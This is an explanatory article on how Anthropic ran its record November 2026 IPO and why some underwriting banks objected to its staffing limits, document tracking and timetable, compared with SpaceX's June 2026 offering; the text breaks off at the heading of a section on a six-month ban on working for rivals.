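# How Anthropic ran its 2026 IPO and why some of its Wall Street underwriters objected

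## What underwriters do, and the Anthropic offering in outline

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. The company, called the issuer, usually sells the shares to a group of investment banks, the underwriters, rather than directly to investors. The underwriters buy the shares at a small discount, resell them to investors at the offer price, and share legal liability for the prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers.

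Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Its IPO was the largest on record, and the 22 banks that underwrote it earned more than half a billion dollars, but some of their bankers were unhappy with the process. Two days after the deal closed, Echo Wang and Milana Vinn (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*, that Anthropic had restricted who could work on the offering, whom those people could work for afterwards and how they could read the documents.

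### From confidential draft to closing

To start an American IPO, a company drafts a registration statement, known as Form S-1, which it can submit confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it, sometimes over several rounds, before the public can read it. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026. This did not commit it to an IPO. Anthropic (2026) said the submission gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions, and the company had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

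An issuer has usually chosen its main banks by this point, because much of their advice comes before the public filing. They advise on when to list, what the company might be worth and how to explain the business to investors. They and their lawyers also carry out due diligence, which means questioning the issuer's managers and checking the draft against its contracts and accounts. On 2 June, the day after Anthropic's submission, Bloomberg reported that the company had picked Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead the offering, with JPMorgan Chase also on the deal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. Anthropic was then considering a listing as early as October.

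Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. The filing ran to 335 pages, as the Associated Press reported in *AI giant Anthropic files papers for what may be largest IPO* (2026). It included most of what an investor would want to know about the company, but not the terms of the sale. The share count, price range and banks' discount are all blank on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cover also carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus. SEC staff review what a company discloses but do not vouch for it, which leaves much of the checking to the banks.

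An issuer updates the S-1 as the deal advances, and each new version is called an S-1/A. Anthropic filed three. According to a guide by Andrei Bercea of the consumer finance site Financer, based on the final prospectus, the first added third-quarter results on 2 November, and the second added the price range and the number of shares on 10 November (Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*). Anthropic filed the third, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November, the day before pricing.

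Once the price range is set, executives and bankers can begin the roadshow, in which they present the company to investors. *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that, under SEC procedures, an issuer that began with a confidential draft must publish its S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow. Anthropic launched its roadshow on 10 November, 15 days after its public filing and the first day the rule allowed. Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company also posted an eleven-chapter roadshow video on its IPO website, including chapters on its approach to computing power, its safety research, its financial model and the insurer AIG.

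During a roadshow, the banks mainly provide access to investors. Their sales staff call the pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds they know can place very large orders. Each investor says how many shares it would like and sometimes the highest price it would pay, and the banks record these indications in a list called the order book. The indications aren't binding, because US law forbids anyone to accept an offer to buy before the SEC declares the registration statement effective. Still, the issuer can use the book to see how much demand exists at each price. Wang and Vinn reported that Anthropic's book contained orders for many times the number of shares on offer.

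Anthropic priced the offering on 18 November. The lead banks recommend a price based on the order book, and the issuer decides. Anthropic chose $83, five dollars above the top of the range, and raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the registration effective that day. Anthropic registered the extra shares through a short supplementary filing that took effect immediately.

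Underwriters also commit to buying the shares at this point. By Bercea's reading of the final prospectus, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley agreed to buy 200.9 million shares each, or about $16.7 billion worth each at the offer price. Their risk is far smaller than that sum because banks sign only once they have investors lined up to buy the shares. The banks then allocate the shares, deciding with the issuer how many each investor gets. When orders are for many times the available stock, most investors get less than they asked for. Individual investors received less than 20% of Anthropic's shares, partly through brokers such as Charles Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood.

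Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT, with a first trade well above the $83 offering price. The offering closed on 20 November, meaning that the underwriters paid Anthropic and Anthropic delivered the shares. Until then, the investors who bought at $83 held confirmed allocations, and Anthropic had not received the proceeds.

### What the banks earn and what they risk

Banks earn their fee from the underwriting spread, the difference between what investors pay and what the issuer receives. Bankers quote it as a percentage or in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent. With a hypothetical spread of 1%, a bank would resell a share at $83 and pay the issuer $82.17. Anthropic's actual spread brought the two lead banks $113 million each, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*.

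In return, the banks lend their names to the prospectus and take on legal liability for it. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or leaves out something material. They can sue the issuer, which has almost no defence, and every underwriter. An underwriter is not liable if it can show that it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was accurate and complete. For audited accounts and other parts that an expert has signed off on, it needs to show only that it had no reason to doubt them. The Act generally caps an underwriter's damages at the total offer price of the shares it underwrote. For Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, that is the same $16.7 billion each, before any extra shares.

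Few cases come close to such sums, and issuers normally agree by contract to cover their underwriters' losses from this kind of suit. But the due diligence defence explains a good deal about how bankers behave. A bank can use it only if it did the due diligence, and its lawyers would bring to court the record of who read which draft, what they asked and what they were told. A bank that had too little time with a filing is still liable for it. Bankers therefore have a legal reason, and not only a practical one, to want full documents early and enough staff to read them.

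The banks' last job is to support the price in the first weeks of trading. They do this with a greenshoe, or over-allotment option, which gives them the right, usually for 30 days, to buy extra shares from the issuer at the offer price. Industry rules limit the extra shares to 15% of the offering, and Anthropic granted the full 15%, or 147 million shares on top of 980 million.

The underwriters initially sell investors more shares than they have bought, here 1,127 million against 980 million, which leaves them short 147 million shares. If the price fell to $75, the banks would buy the missing shares in the market for $8 less than investors paid them, and their buying would help hold the price up. If the price rose to $111.50, where Anthropic first traded, buying those shares would cost the banks about $4.2 billion more than they had received for them. They would instead exercise the option,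 and Anthropic would issue them new shares, closing the short position without a loss.

A greenshoe lets banks support a falling share price without risking losses if the price rises, and it gives the issuer more money when demand is high. Anthropic's underwriters had exercised theirs in full by the closing on 20 November. Banks ordinarily earn the spread on these shares too, and the October S-1 let them buy the shares at the offer price less the underwriting discount. But Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Wang and Vinn that Anthropic had negotiated the fee on these shares down to zero.

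### Who was in the syndicate

The underwriters on an offering are together called the syndicate. They have grand and nearly identical titles but do very different work. In its notice of the closing, Anthropic (2026) listed its 22 banks in four tiers.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were the lead book-running managers, or lead bookrunners. Lead bookrunners advise the issuer on price, run the due diligence, control the order book and handle trading support after the listing. They also negotiate and sign the underwriting agreement as representatives of the other underwriters. Both banks had held the same role in SpaceX's IPO five months earlier.

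Eight banks were book-running managers: J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Barclays, Wells Fargo, BofA, Deutsche Bank, RBC and UBS. In a syndicate this large, most bookrunners are what bankers call passive. They bring orders from their own clients and may advise the issuer when it wants advice, but they do not set the price or decide the allocations. Another seven banks, including Jefferies, BNP Paribas and Mizuho, were additional book-running managers, a title that mostly marks a lower rank and a smaller share of the deal. The remaining five were co-managers: BTIG, Cantor, Capital One, Macquarie and Societe Generale. A co-manager has little say in the offering. It takes a small portion of the shares, reaches investors the larger banks might miss, and often has an analyst who will later publish research on the company.

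A co-manager is an underwriter under the Securities Act just as Goldman Sachs is, so it faces the same kind of legal liability, with a lower cap because it underwrites fewer shares. The two leads together took 41% of the base offering, which leaves the other 20 banks an average of about 29 million shares each, worth some $2.4 billion, although the lower tiers would normally take less. Junior banks usually rely on the leads' investigation and receive drafts late in the process.

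An issuer raising this much money has good reason to hire many banks, since each one adds investors, but doing so also means sharing banks with competitors. In June, The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was preparing its own filing with Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and JPMorgan. All four ended up in the top two tiers of Anthropic's syndicate.

### How much the offering raised

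Press accounts put the size of the deal at anywhere from $81 billion to nearly $120 billion. The figures are compatible but differ in whether they include the greenshoe and whether they include a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies, which Anthropic completed at the same time and price.

| What the figure includes | Shares (millions) | Total at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO without the greenshoe | 980.0 | $81.3 billion |
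| IPO with the greenshoe | 1,127.0 | $93.5 billion |
| IPO without the greenshoe, plus the private placement | 1,293.3 | $107.3 billion |
| IPO with the greenshoe, plus the private placement | 1,440.3 | $119.5 billion |

The separate sale was a private placement, in which Anthropic sold shares directly to chosen buyers without registering the sale with the SEC. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC paid $26.0 billion for 313 million shares of non-voting Class N stock. Bercea notes that Google and Nvidia each paid about $10 billion. The placement was not part of the IPO, and the public offering did not depend on it. A total that includes the placement measures how much stock was sold that week, not how much the public offering raised.

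For the IPO alone, $93.5 billion is the better figure because the banks exercised the greenshoe. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that before fees, and its seven co-founders received just under $2 billion for 23.6 million of their own shares.

Comparisons with SpaceX need the same care. The Associated Press gave SpaceX's June total as a record $86 billion, while *Anthropic IPO Preview* takes $75.0 billion from SpaceX's prospectus. The difference is almost certainly a 15% greenshoe, which would bring $75.0 billion to $86.3 billion. Anthropic's offering was larger on either basis, at $81.3 billion against $75.0 billion without the greenshoe and $93.5 billion against $86 billion with it. Comparing Anthropic's smaller figure with SpaceX's larger one would wrongly put Anthropic second. For about a week Anthropic's offering did look smaller, because the 825 million shares would have raised $61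 billion at the middle of the first price range, the estimate in Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. It passed SpaceX's only when Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares.

### The Reuters report as evidence

The dates and totals come from filings and company announcements, but almost everything known about how Anthropic treated its bankers comes from the Reuters report of 22 November. The people who spoke to Reuters complained of a compressed timetable with last-minute changes, late financial projections, and hurried approval of documents. They also complained that some banks were limited to four bankers per team, that Anthropic wanted to bar core deal staff from working for rivals for six months, and that the document system tracked readers and would not let them save copies.

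None of these people gave their names. Wang and Vinn describe them as several people close to the process, without saying how many or which banks they came from, so it is unclear whether the complaints came mostly from the lead banks or from those near the bottom of the list. Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley declined to comment. The agreements that Anthropic asked bank officers to sign are not public, so we don't know their exact wording or what would happen to a banker who broke one.

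Some details are less well supported than others. Several people described the four-banker limit, but only one attributed it to Anthropic's fear of leaks, and that person said this was "likely" the reason. The complaint about saving copies also came from one person. Bankers who have just been through a difficult deal have their own reasons to describe the client as difficult. Reuters is also involved in the story, because it published details from the draft S-1 nearly four weeks before the filing became public, the sort of leak that the document controls were meant to prevent. These points don't make the account unlikely, since Reuters had several sources and a refusal to comment is not a denial. But later coverage adds little confirmation. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), which The Next Web published the following day, relies on Reuters for its description of the restrictions.

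Outsiders can partly check the complaint about the timetable, but no public record offers a similar check on the four-banker limit or the six-month ban. IPO Monitor, an anonymous tracking site, puts the usual wait between a public S-1 and pricing at four to ten weeks, citing Arm, Reddit and Klaviyo among its examples. Anthropic took 23 days. Its confidential stage lasted 147 days, within the site's normal range of 60 to 180, so any time pressure on the bankers came after the filing was public. The site's ranges are rough and it does not explain how it arrived at them, but they fit what the bankers told Reuters.

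## How SpaceX directed its banks in June 2026

Reuters compares Anthropic's IPO with that of SpaceX, which went public five months earlier with many of the same banks. SpaceX builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Reuters counts it among the AI companies because it merged in February 2026 with Elon Musk's xAI, which owns the chatbot Grok and the social network X.

SpaceX announced in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) that it had priced 555,555,555 shares at $135 each on 11 June. The sale raised $75 billion before the greenshoe and valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). The previous record was the $25.6 billion Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. SpaceX shares began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June under the symbol SPCX.

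By the closing on 15 June, the underwriters had fully exercised their option to buy 83.3 million extra shares (the greenshoe). SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion, although all the shares sold, at $135 each, come to $86.3 billion. The difference is close to the banks' fee, so the company's figure is probably what it received after paying them.

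Reports differ on whether SpaceX had 22 or 23 banks. The pricing notice lists 23, and the closing notice lists 22, omitting Allen & Company. Ten were bookrunners, and the same ten later filled the top two tiers of Anthropic's syndicate.

### A price set before the roadshow

SpaceX gave its banks a single expected price of $135 a share instead of a range. The price appeared in the preliminary prospectus in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June. The roadshow began the next day, and Wang (2026) reported in *SpaceX tells banks it won't move its $135-a-share IPO price* that the company had told the banks it was set on that figure. Her sources said SpaceX could still change its decision, but it kept the price at $135.

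Bankers began sounding out large investors before Musk set the price, starting at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, according to the Financial Times' *How Wall Street pulled off the biggest IPO in history for SpaceX*. One banker told the paper that Musk listened to investors and then named a price for them to accept or refuse. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX sets terms for record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) suggested that the single price and short roadshow might mean the company had already lined up large commitments. SpaceX therefore took investors' views into account early and in private, and the order book could no longer raise or lower the price.

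This took away much of the work that lead bookrunners usually do in the last week of an IPO. It also left them no obvious remedy for weak demand, but they didn't need one because investors ordered about three times the stock on offer.

Companies usually hold the pricing meeting after the market closes at 4 p.m., so that sudden news can't disturb the sale, but SpaceX finished its meeting and published the price just after 3 p.m. Bloomberg's *Why Musk Raced to Take SpaceX Public in the World's Biggest IPO* (2026) describes this as part of a general rush, in which Musk and his executives pressed everyone on the deal to move faster.

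### Lanes and order targets

In most IPOs the banks compete for investors' orders. According to Reuters' *How Musk's tactics left investors clamoring for SpaceX stock and ignoring risks* (2026), SpaceX instead assigned banks to particular groups of investors and parts of the world, which people in the market called a "lane" structure. The company told some banks what types of investor to bring and how large an order to fill, in some cases a few billion dollars.

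Five people familiar with the matter described these instructions to Reuters. Wang and Vinn repeated them in November in nearly the same words, but Wang reported both stories, so the second adds little independent support. The public documents are consistent with SpaceX assigning banks by country. In its pricing notice, SpaceX directed Japanese buyers to Mizuho and two local brokers for the prospectus, and Canadian buyers to RBC.

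Earlier in the year, The Information, a technology news site, likened SpaceX's plan for dividing up bank roles to the lineup for Alibaba, the Chinese internet company that held the largest US IPO before SpaceX's. A person familiar with the SpaceX deal defended the lanes to Reuters, saying the company wanted each bank to do its fair share and have "accountability and ownership". That aim is reasonable with 23 banks, because several may call the same fund while others wait for the leads to bring in the orders. But banks have less freedom to choose which clients to approach when they are assigned lanes, and a target gives them a reason to press clients to buy.

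SpaceX kept control of how its shares were allocated. The night before pricing, bankers worked past midnight at Goldman Sachs in New York while Musk watched by video. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and Bret Johnsen, its chief financial officer, went through the largest orders and moved shares between sovereign wealth funds and big American institutions. Issuers always have a say in allocation, but they seldom get involved in this much detail. More than 20 investors each received over $1 billion of stock.

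SpaceX wanted investors who would keep their shares. A hedge fund's chief investment officer told the Financial Times that SpaceX's bankers had asked for proof of cash in the fund's account, a request he had never seen in dozens of IPOs. His fund asked for $200 million of shares and got about $80 million. Hedge funds got roughly 10% of the offering and individual investors got 20%. The other 70% went to sovereign wealth funds, longtime friends of Musk and "long-only" managers, who buy shares to hold and don't bet on falling prices.

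Before the listing, Reuters had reported that 30% of the offering was set aside for individuals. SpaceX may have cut that portion, or the two outlets may have counted differently, since the company also reserved up to 5% for employees and people its executives named, and reporters could classify those buyers in more than one way. Either way, SpaceX chose to make the retail portion large. Johnsen told the whole syndicate at a kickoff meeting on 6 April that the company was doing so "intentionally", to recognise long-time supporters of the company and Musk.

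### What the banks did not know

Banks joined the SpaceX deal without knowing how much they would be paid, according to Reuters' sources. They must have known by pricing, when banks sign the underwriting agreement that sets their fee (the underwriting discount), but they had committed months of work before they knew it.

Some bankers also complained that SpaceX kept financial and other information private, which Wang and Vinn say made it hard for advisers to do their jobs. The company had long withheld such information from outsiders. One fund manager who bought $10 million of its stock in 2018 told Reuters that he eventually got revenue and growth figures but never a balance sheet. A private investor can accept that risk, but an underwriter's defence against a lawsuit depends on having investigated the company.

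The Financial Times' account, based on interviews with several advisers, seems to conflict with this. It reported that bankers from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley moved to California for much of the six-month process and worked beside SpaceX staff on an open floor. Goldman's Kim Posnett led the drafting of the prospectus from December. The most likely explanation is that the two lead banks saw much more than the others, but neither outlet says which banks its sources came from.

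SpaceX's deals surprised even the lead banks. While they were drafting the prospectus, SpaceX merged with xAI, then agreed a $60 billion option to buy Cursor, an AI coding company, and then signed large deals to rent computing power to Anthropic and Google. The advisers had to redraft the prospectus several times. Valida Pau of The Information described the offering as "anything but normal" in *How Musk Kept Bankers Guessing in Sprint to SpaceX IPO* (2026).

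Bloomberg's *SpaceX Leaves Some Banks Peeved at Junior Roles in IPO Lineup* (2026) reported on 10 June that several banks, including Societe Generale and Mizuho, had learned only shortly before the sale that they would have the junior role of co-manager. The role came with relatively small fees and no "credit", which for bankers usually means a place in the league tables, rankings by deal volume that banks show to future clients.

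SpaceX's paperwork left room for confusion about the banks' roles. The cover of the 3 June filing listed all 23 banks as "Joint Book-Running Managers", and Renaissance Capital, reading the filing that day, counted Societe Generale as a bookrunner. Eight days later, the pricing notice listed 13 of the 23 as co-managers, including Societe Generale and Mizuho. Mizuho had particular reason to be annoyed if it was helping to run a public offer in Japan for a co-manager's reward. Anthropic later gave Mizuho a higher title but made Societe Generale a co-manager again.

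In April the New York Times reported that Musk also required banks and other firms working on the SpaceX IPO to buy subscriptions to Grok, and that some had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on it. Reuters relayed the story but did not confirm it. Four of the five lead banks declined to comment and the fifth did not immediately respond. According to MediaPost's *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs*, the Times had four unnamed sources, and Musk also told the banks to advertise on X. The claim is specific and comes from a careful newspaper, but it rests on the Times report alone.

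### Musk's public statements and the quiet period

Under American securities law, a company may not offer shares to the general public until it publicly files its registration statement, and the SEC can count publicity that stirs up interest as an offer. Private talks with large institutions are exempt, so bankers could approach investors in Davos. After filing, the company may make oral offers, but written offers must be in the prospectus or a "free writing prospectus", which is extra marketing material that the company usually has to file with the SEC.

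Lawyers call a breach of these rules gun-jumping. The SEC can respond by delaying the offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. Most companies therefore stay well within the limits and observe a quiet period, in which executives avoid interviews. Google had to include the full text of an old *Playboy* interview with its founders in an amended prospectus after the magazine published it just before the company's 2004 IPO.

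Musk was much less careful, as Dakin Campbell of The Information reported in June. On a podcast in February, he said he had to watch his words about any company that might list, then described SpaceX's plan for data centres in space. In late May he posted details of the computing deal with Anthropic that were missing from the prospectus, including that it guaranteed SpaceX only 180 days of revenue. SpaceX later added them to the filing. On 4 June the company streamed on X an interview of Musk by Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, in front of hundreds of the bank's clients. The IPO website also linked to a recorded interview with Johnsen.

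Much of this was unusual but not clearly unlawful. SEC rules treat a talk given live to a live audience as oral, even if the company streams it, so the JPMorgan event was probably allowed. SpaceX also filed some of its promotion in the proper form, such as its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) for retail investors in Britain. The podcast and the post about Anthropic are harder to defend, because Musk gave the interview before any public filing and used the post to tell his followers something important that the prospectus had left out. The SEC still let the offering go ahead after four rounds of comments, a normal number according to the newsletter Deep Quarry.

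Banks and their lawyers have traditionally restrained talkative clients, because investors can sue them too. Campbell argues that SpaceX weakened this check as well, since its bylaws limit shareholder lawsuits and send some disputes to arbitration. The effect on the banks is less certain, because a company's bylaws may not cover claims against its banks, and underwriters rarely end up paying in such cases anyway. Dimon's part in the 4 June event suggests that at least one lead bank was happy to help with the publicity.

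### The share price after listing

SpaceX shares closed their first day up 19%, at about $161. Wang and Vinn give the later peak as $201.80 on 16 June but don't say whether that was a closing price or the highest trade of the day. By mid-July the shares had fallen below $135 for the first time.

SpaceX's shares recovered and then slipped again. They were at $145.23 in late October and $127.44 on 27 November, 37% below the June peak, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) reports that they traded at about $134 before the market opened on 7 December. At that price, investors who bought in the IPO had roughly broken even after six months, and those who bought near the peak had lost about a third.

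### How Anthropic's approach differed

Both companies hurried their banks, and bankers on both deals complained about missing or late financial information. Otherwise the two issuers controlled different things.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fixed at $135 before the roadshow | Range of $70 to $78, raised to $83 after orders came in |
| Selling | Lanes, investor types and, for some banks, order targets | No such instructions in the Reuters report |
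| Bank staff | Lead bankers worked at SpaceX's offices for months | Four per team at some banks, with a six-month limit on work for rivals |
| Publicity | Interviews, posts and a livestreamed event | Recorded roadshow video and a strong concern about leaks |

SpaceX told its banks how to sell its shares, which is their main job. Anthropic largely left the selling to its banks and priced its shares in the ordinary way, but it intervened in how they staffed the deal and handled its documents, which banks normally decide for themselves.

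SpaceX also had rivals, because xAI competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors already expected those two to list in the autumn. Yet none of these accounts mentions SpaceX asking bankers to stay away from either company, so competition for banks doesn't fully explain the difference between SpaceX and Anthropic. Musk was telling the public as much as he could about SpaceX, whereas several of Wang and Vinn's sources attributed Anthropic's demands to "extreme caution".

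## Four-banker teams and tracked documents

Anthropic told some of its 22 underwriters to put no more than four bankers each on the deal and asked that those four be senior. Wang and Vinn do not say which banks these were. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley seem unlikely to have run the largest IPO on record with four people each, so the rule most likely applied to banks lower in the syndicate. The source who attributed the limit to fear of leaks also said the banks found a way around it, but did not say how.

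### What a team of four can cover

A bank normally draws its IPO team from several departments. Industry bankers, in this case from the technology group, know the company and its competitors and usually won the bank its place on the deal. Equity capital markets bankers advise on timing, size and price. In-house lawyers and compliance staff review the bank's legal exposure and keep the list of people who know about the deal. Salespeople join when marketing starts, and by then they can work largely from the public filing.

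Junior analysts and associates put in most of the hours. They build the valuation model, trace the numbers in the draft prospectus back to the company's records, take notes on due diligence calls and check each new draft against the previous one.

It is unclear from the reporting whether lawyers and salespeople counted towards the four. If Anthropic was worried about leaks, the limit probably covered the people who could see confidential documents. A bank that filled its places with two senior industry bankers and two senior capital markets bankers would then have nobody to do the junior work. The senior bankers would have to check the figures themselves or rely on another bank. They would also have no cover when one of them was travelling or busy with another client.

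A co-manager could accept this limit, since it relies mostly on the lead banks' investigation. The limit would be harder on a second-tier bank, which underwrites more shares and has to satisfy its own internal committee before committing to buy them.

Under almost any assumptions, smaller teams reduce Anthropic's risk of a leak without eliminating it. Suppose that each of the 22 banks would otherwise have used ten people, and that each person had a 0.5% chance of talking to a reporter during the deal. The chance that at least one of them talks is 67% with 220 people and 36% with 88, or four per bank. These inputs are invented, and Anthropic limited only some of the banks. Smaller teams also leave fewer suspects if something does leak.

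The request for senior staff is harder to assess, because senior bankers have more to lose by breaking a client's confidence but are also the people reporters try hardest to get to know.

The workaround may have undone some of the benefit. If the four approved bankers passed work to colleagues who were not on the list, Anthropic no longer knew who had seen its information. A complete list of, say, ten bankers would be more useful for tracing a leak than a list of four that left out six others.

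### How the document tracking worked

Anthropic shared documents with most of its banks on NetRoadshow instead of sending ordinary PDFs. NetRoadshow is an online platform best known for showing companies' roadshow presentations to investors. According to Wang and Vinn, it logged who opened a document and which pages they looked at. Each document carried the banker's name as a watermark, and bankers could not save copies. Companies that are up for sale often use similar controls when they let bidders read their contracts in an online "data room", but underwriters are more used to receiving drafts as files they can keep.

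Suppose a newspaper prints the size of a contract that appears only on page 212 of one draft. Anthropic's lawyers could use the log to list everyone who had opened that page before the story ran, which might narrow the possible sources from 150 people to a dozen. If the reporter published an image of the page, the watermark could identify the source. An investigation would rarely go so smoothly, but much of the tracking's value is in deterring leaks, because a banker who might have casually forwarded a PDF to a colleague now has to assume that the client could find out.

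The log is least useful for tracing leaks of the most newsworthy facts. Revenue, losses and cash appear near the front of a prospectus, where almost every reader sees them, so a search of the log would return almost every name. The platform also can't detect a phone call, handwritten notes or a photograph of the screen. A photograph would include the watermark, but a careful reporter would describe the page rather than publish the image. Anthropic's staff, auditors and lawyers knew much of the same information, and some of the banks apparently received documents by another route.

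The controls also slowed people who had to compare drafts. Bankers and lawyers usually run two versions of a document through software that marks every insertion and deletion. A reader who can't save either version needs someone else to post a marked copy, or has to put two windows side by side and look for the changes. Someone checking a 335-page filing by eye could easily miss a changed sentence in a risk factor.

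Nobody has reported the details that would show how serious this was. Anthropic may have posted marked copies along with each draft. The underwriters' outside lawyers, who normally do the closest reading, may have had ordinary files. If so, the bankers' complaint was mostly about inconvenience.

A page-by-page log could also strengthen a bank's due diligence defence by helping to prove that its team read the filing, or weaken it by showing that nobody at the bank opened the section that turned out to be misleading.

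### Why an issuer wants a confidential draft

Companies planning an IPO once had to file even their first draft publicly. This revealed both their plan to go public and the business details in the filing, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. In 2012 the JOBS Act let "emerging growth companies", which must have less than $1 billion in annual revenue, adjusted for inflation, submit drafts for confidential review. In 2017 the SEC's staff began accepting confidential drafts from all issuers, which opened this route to companies of Anthropic's size.

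Confidential review lets an issuer settle the SEC's questions before investors or rivals see the document. If the issuer drops the offering, the draft can stay confidential permanently, as LexBlog notes. An issuer that withdraws after filing publicly has shown competitors its costs, contracts and main risks without raising any money.

The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) requires a company that goes ahead with its IPO to make its filing public at least 15 days before its roadshow. Anthropic kept its filing private for as long as this rule allowed.

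The law does little to prevent leaks from banks. WSGR, a law firm with many technology clients, warned in March 2025 that the JOBS Act's confidentiality protections do not cover companies using the SEC staff's version of the confidential review process. It advised them to request confidential treatment under Rule 83, an SEC procedure that helps keep documents from release under freedom of information law. Because that procedure protects drafts held by the SEC, an issuer has to rely on contracts and its own controls to stop bankers from talking.

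An issuer can also wait to formally hire its banks until after SEC review has started. Since March 2025, it has been able to leave the underwriters' names out of its first draft, according to Skadden's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025). Fewer people would then see the early drafts, but the banks that joined late would have less time to investigate the company.

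### The September leak

Reuters and the Financial Times published details from Anthropic's draft anyway on the evening of 28 September, four weeks before the company filed publicly. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026) reported that revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, while the operating loss exceeded $8 billion. Anthropic had spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year and had $518 billion of future obligations for more. Two customers, not named in the report, had provided nearly a quarter of its revenue.

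The leak also showed that 80% of the $518 billion was in supplier contracts that Anthropic could not cancel, or had to pay for even if it left the capacity unused. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* that the draft listed about $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chipmaker Broadcom. The risk factors section was at least 80 pages long and included a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

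It is unclear which version of the draft leaked. Deutscher says that Anthropic prepared the document in June, but she also cites a Financial Times figure of $11.5 billion for second-quarter sales, and that quarter did not end until 30 June. The newspaper may have had a later draft or a separate source. The version matters for tracing the leak because more banks may have had access to a later one.

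Anthropic would have had to publish most of this information within weeks, but the leak still did some damage because parts of the draft were out of date. The draft showed $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. By the time of the public filing, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For four weeks, investors were therefore judging the company on a balance sheet from before its largest fundraising.

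Some coverage also made the losses look worse than they were. The draft reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, and Fortune described the company as "burning cash" on that scale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*). About $34 billion of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge for a rise in the value of financing that could convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic declined to comment on the Reuters story, and could not easily have corrected that impression without risking breaking the gun-jumping rules.

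### Whether the controls worked

No published account dates the four-banker limit, the move to NetRoadshow or the ban on working with rivals, so it is unknown whether any of them came before the September leak. Wang and Vinn write that concern about leaks was strongest after the Reuters story, which suggests that Anthropic tightened at least some of its rules in response. Anthropic was using NetRoadshow by the night of 9 November, when it sent banks the updated filing through the platform, according to The News International's *Anthropic like SpaceX takes an unusual approach to its IPO* (2026), a retelling of the Reuters report.

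Anthropic had reason to worry much earlier. The press reported its choice of lead banks one day after the company submitted the draft. On 14 August, Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* revealed the forecast on which the company's valuation depended. Such internal projections are often more sensitive than anything in the S-1, which mostly reports past results.

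If the controls were already in place in September, they failed when Anthropic had the most to lose. If they came later, they could protect the draft for only four weeks, until the S-1 became public on 26 October. After that, the main secrets left were the price range and the number of shares.

Leaks continued in November, though neither of the two clearest examples shows that the tracking failed. On 6 November, Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) cited four people familiar with investor discussions who described doubts about whether the roadshow would start on time. That information came from conversations, which no document system can log. Three days later, a law firm emailed the banks a PDF with the wrong price terms, and the figures were in the press within hours, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures,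 says revised details to follow* (2026). The PDF was an ordinary file of the kind NetRoadshow was supposed to replace, so the leak is, if anything, a reason to use the platform more consistently.

There is no report that Anthropic identified a leaker, and the number of leaks the controls prevented is unknown. But its caution was reasonable, because four of its banks were reportedly also preparing OpenAI's filing. Banks handle such conflicts with information barriers, which are rules meant to keep one client's secrets from staff who serve another, but a client has few ways to check that these work. A log of who opened which page gave Anthropic some evidence of its own.

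The tracking is therefore easier to defend than the limit on team size. It slowed the bankers down, but Anthropic could have avoided much of the delay by posting a marked comparison with every new draft. The four-banker limit excluded the people who normally catch mistakes, while leaving the banks fully liable for any that got through. Anthropic could instead have asked each bank for a list of named staff, including juniors, and given only those people access to the platform. It would have had to trust more people, but would still have known who had access.

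## The six-month ban on working with rivals

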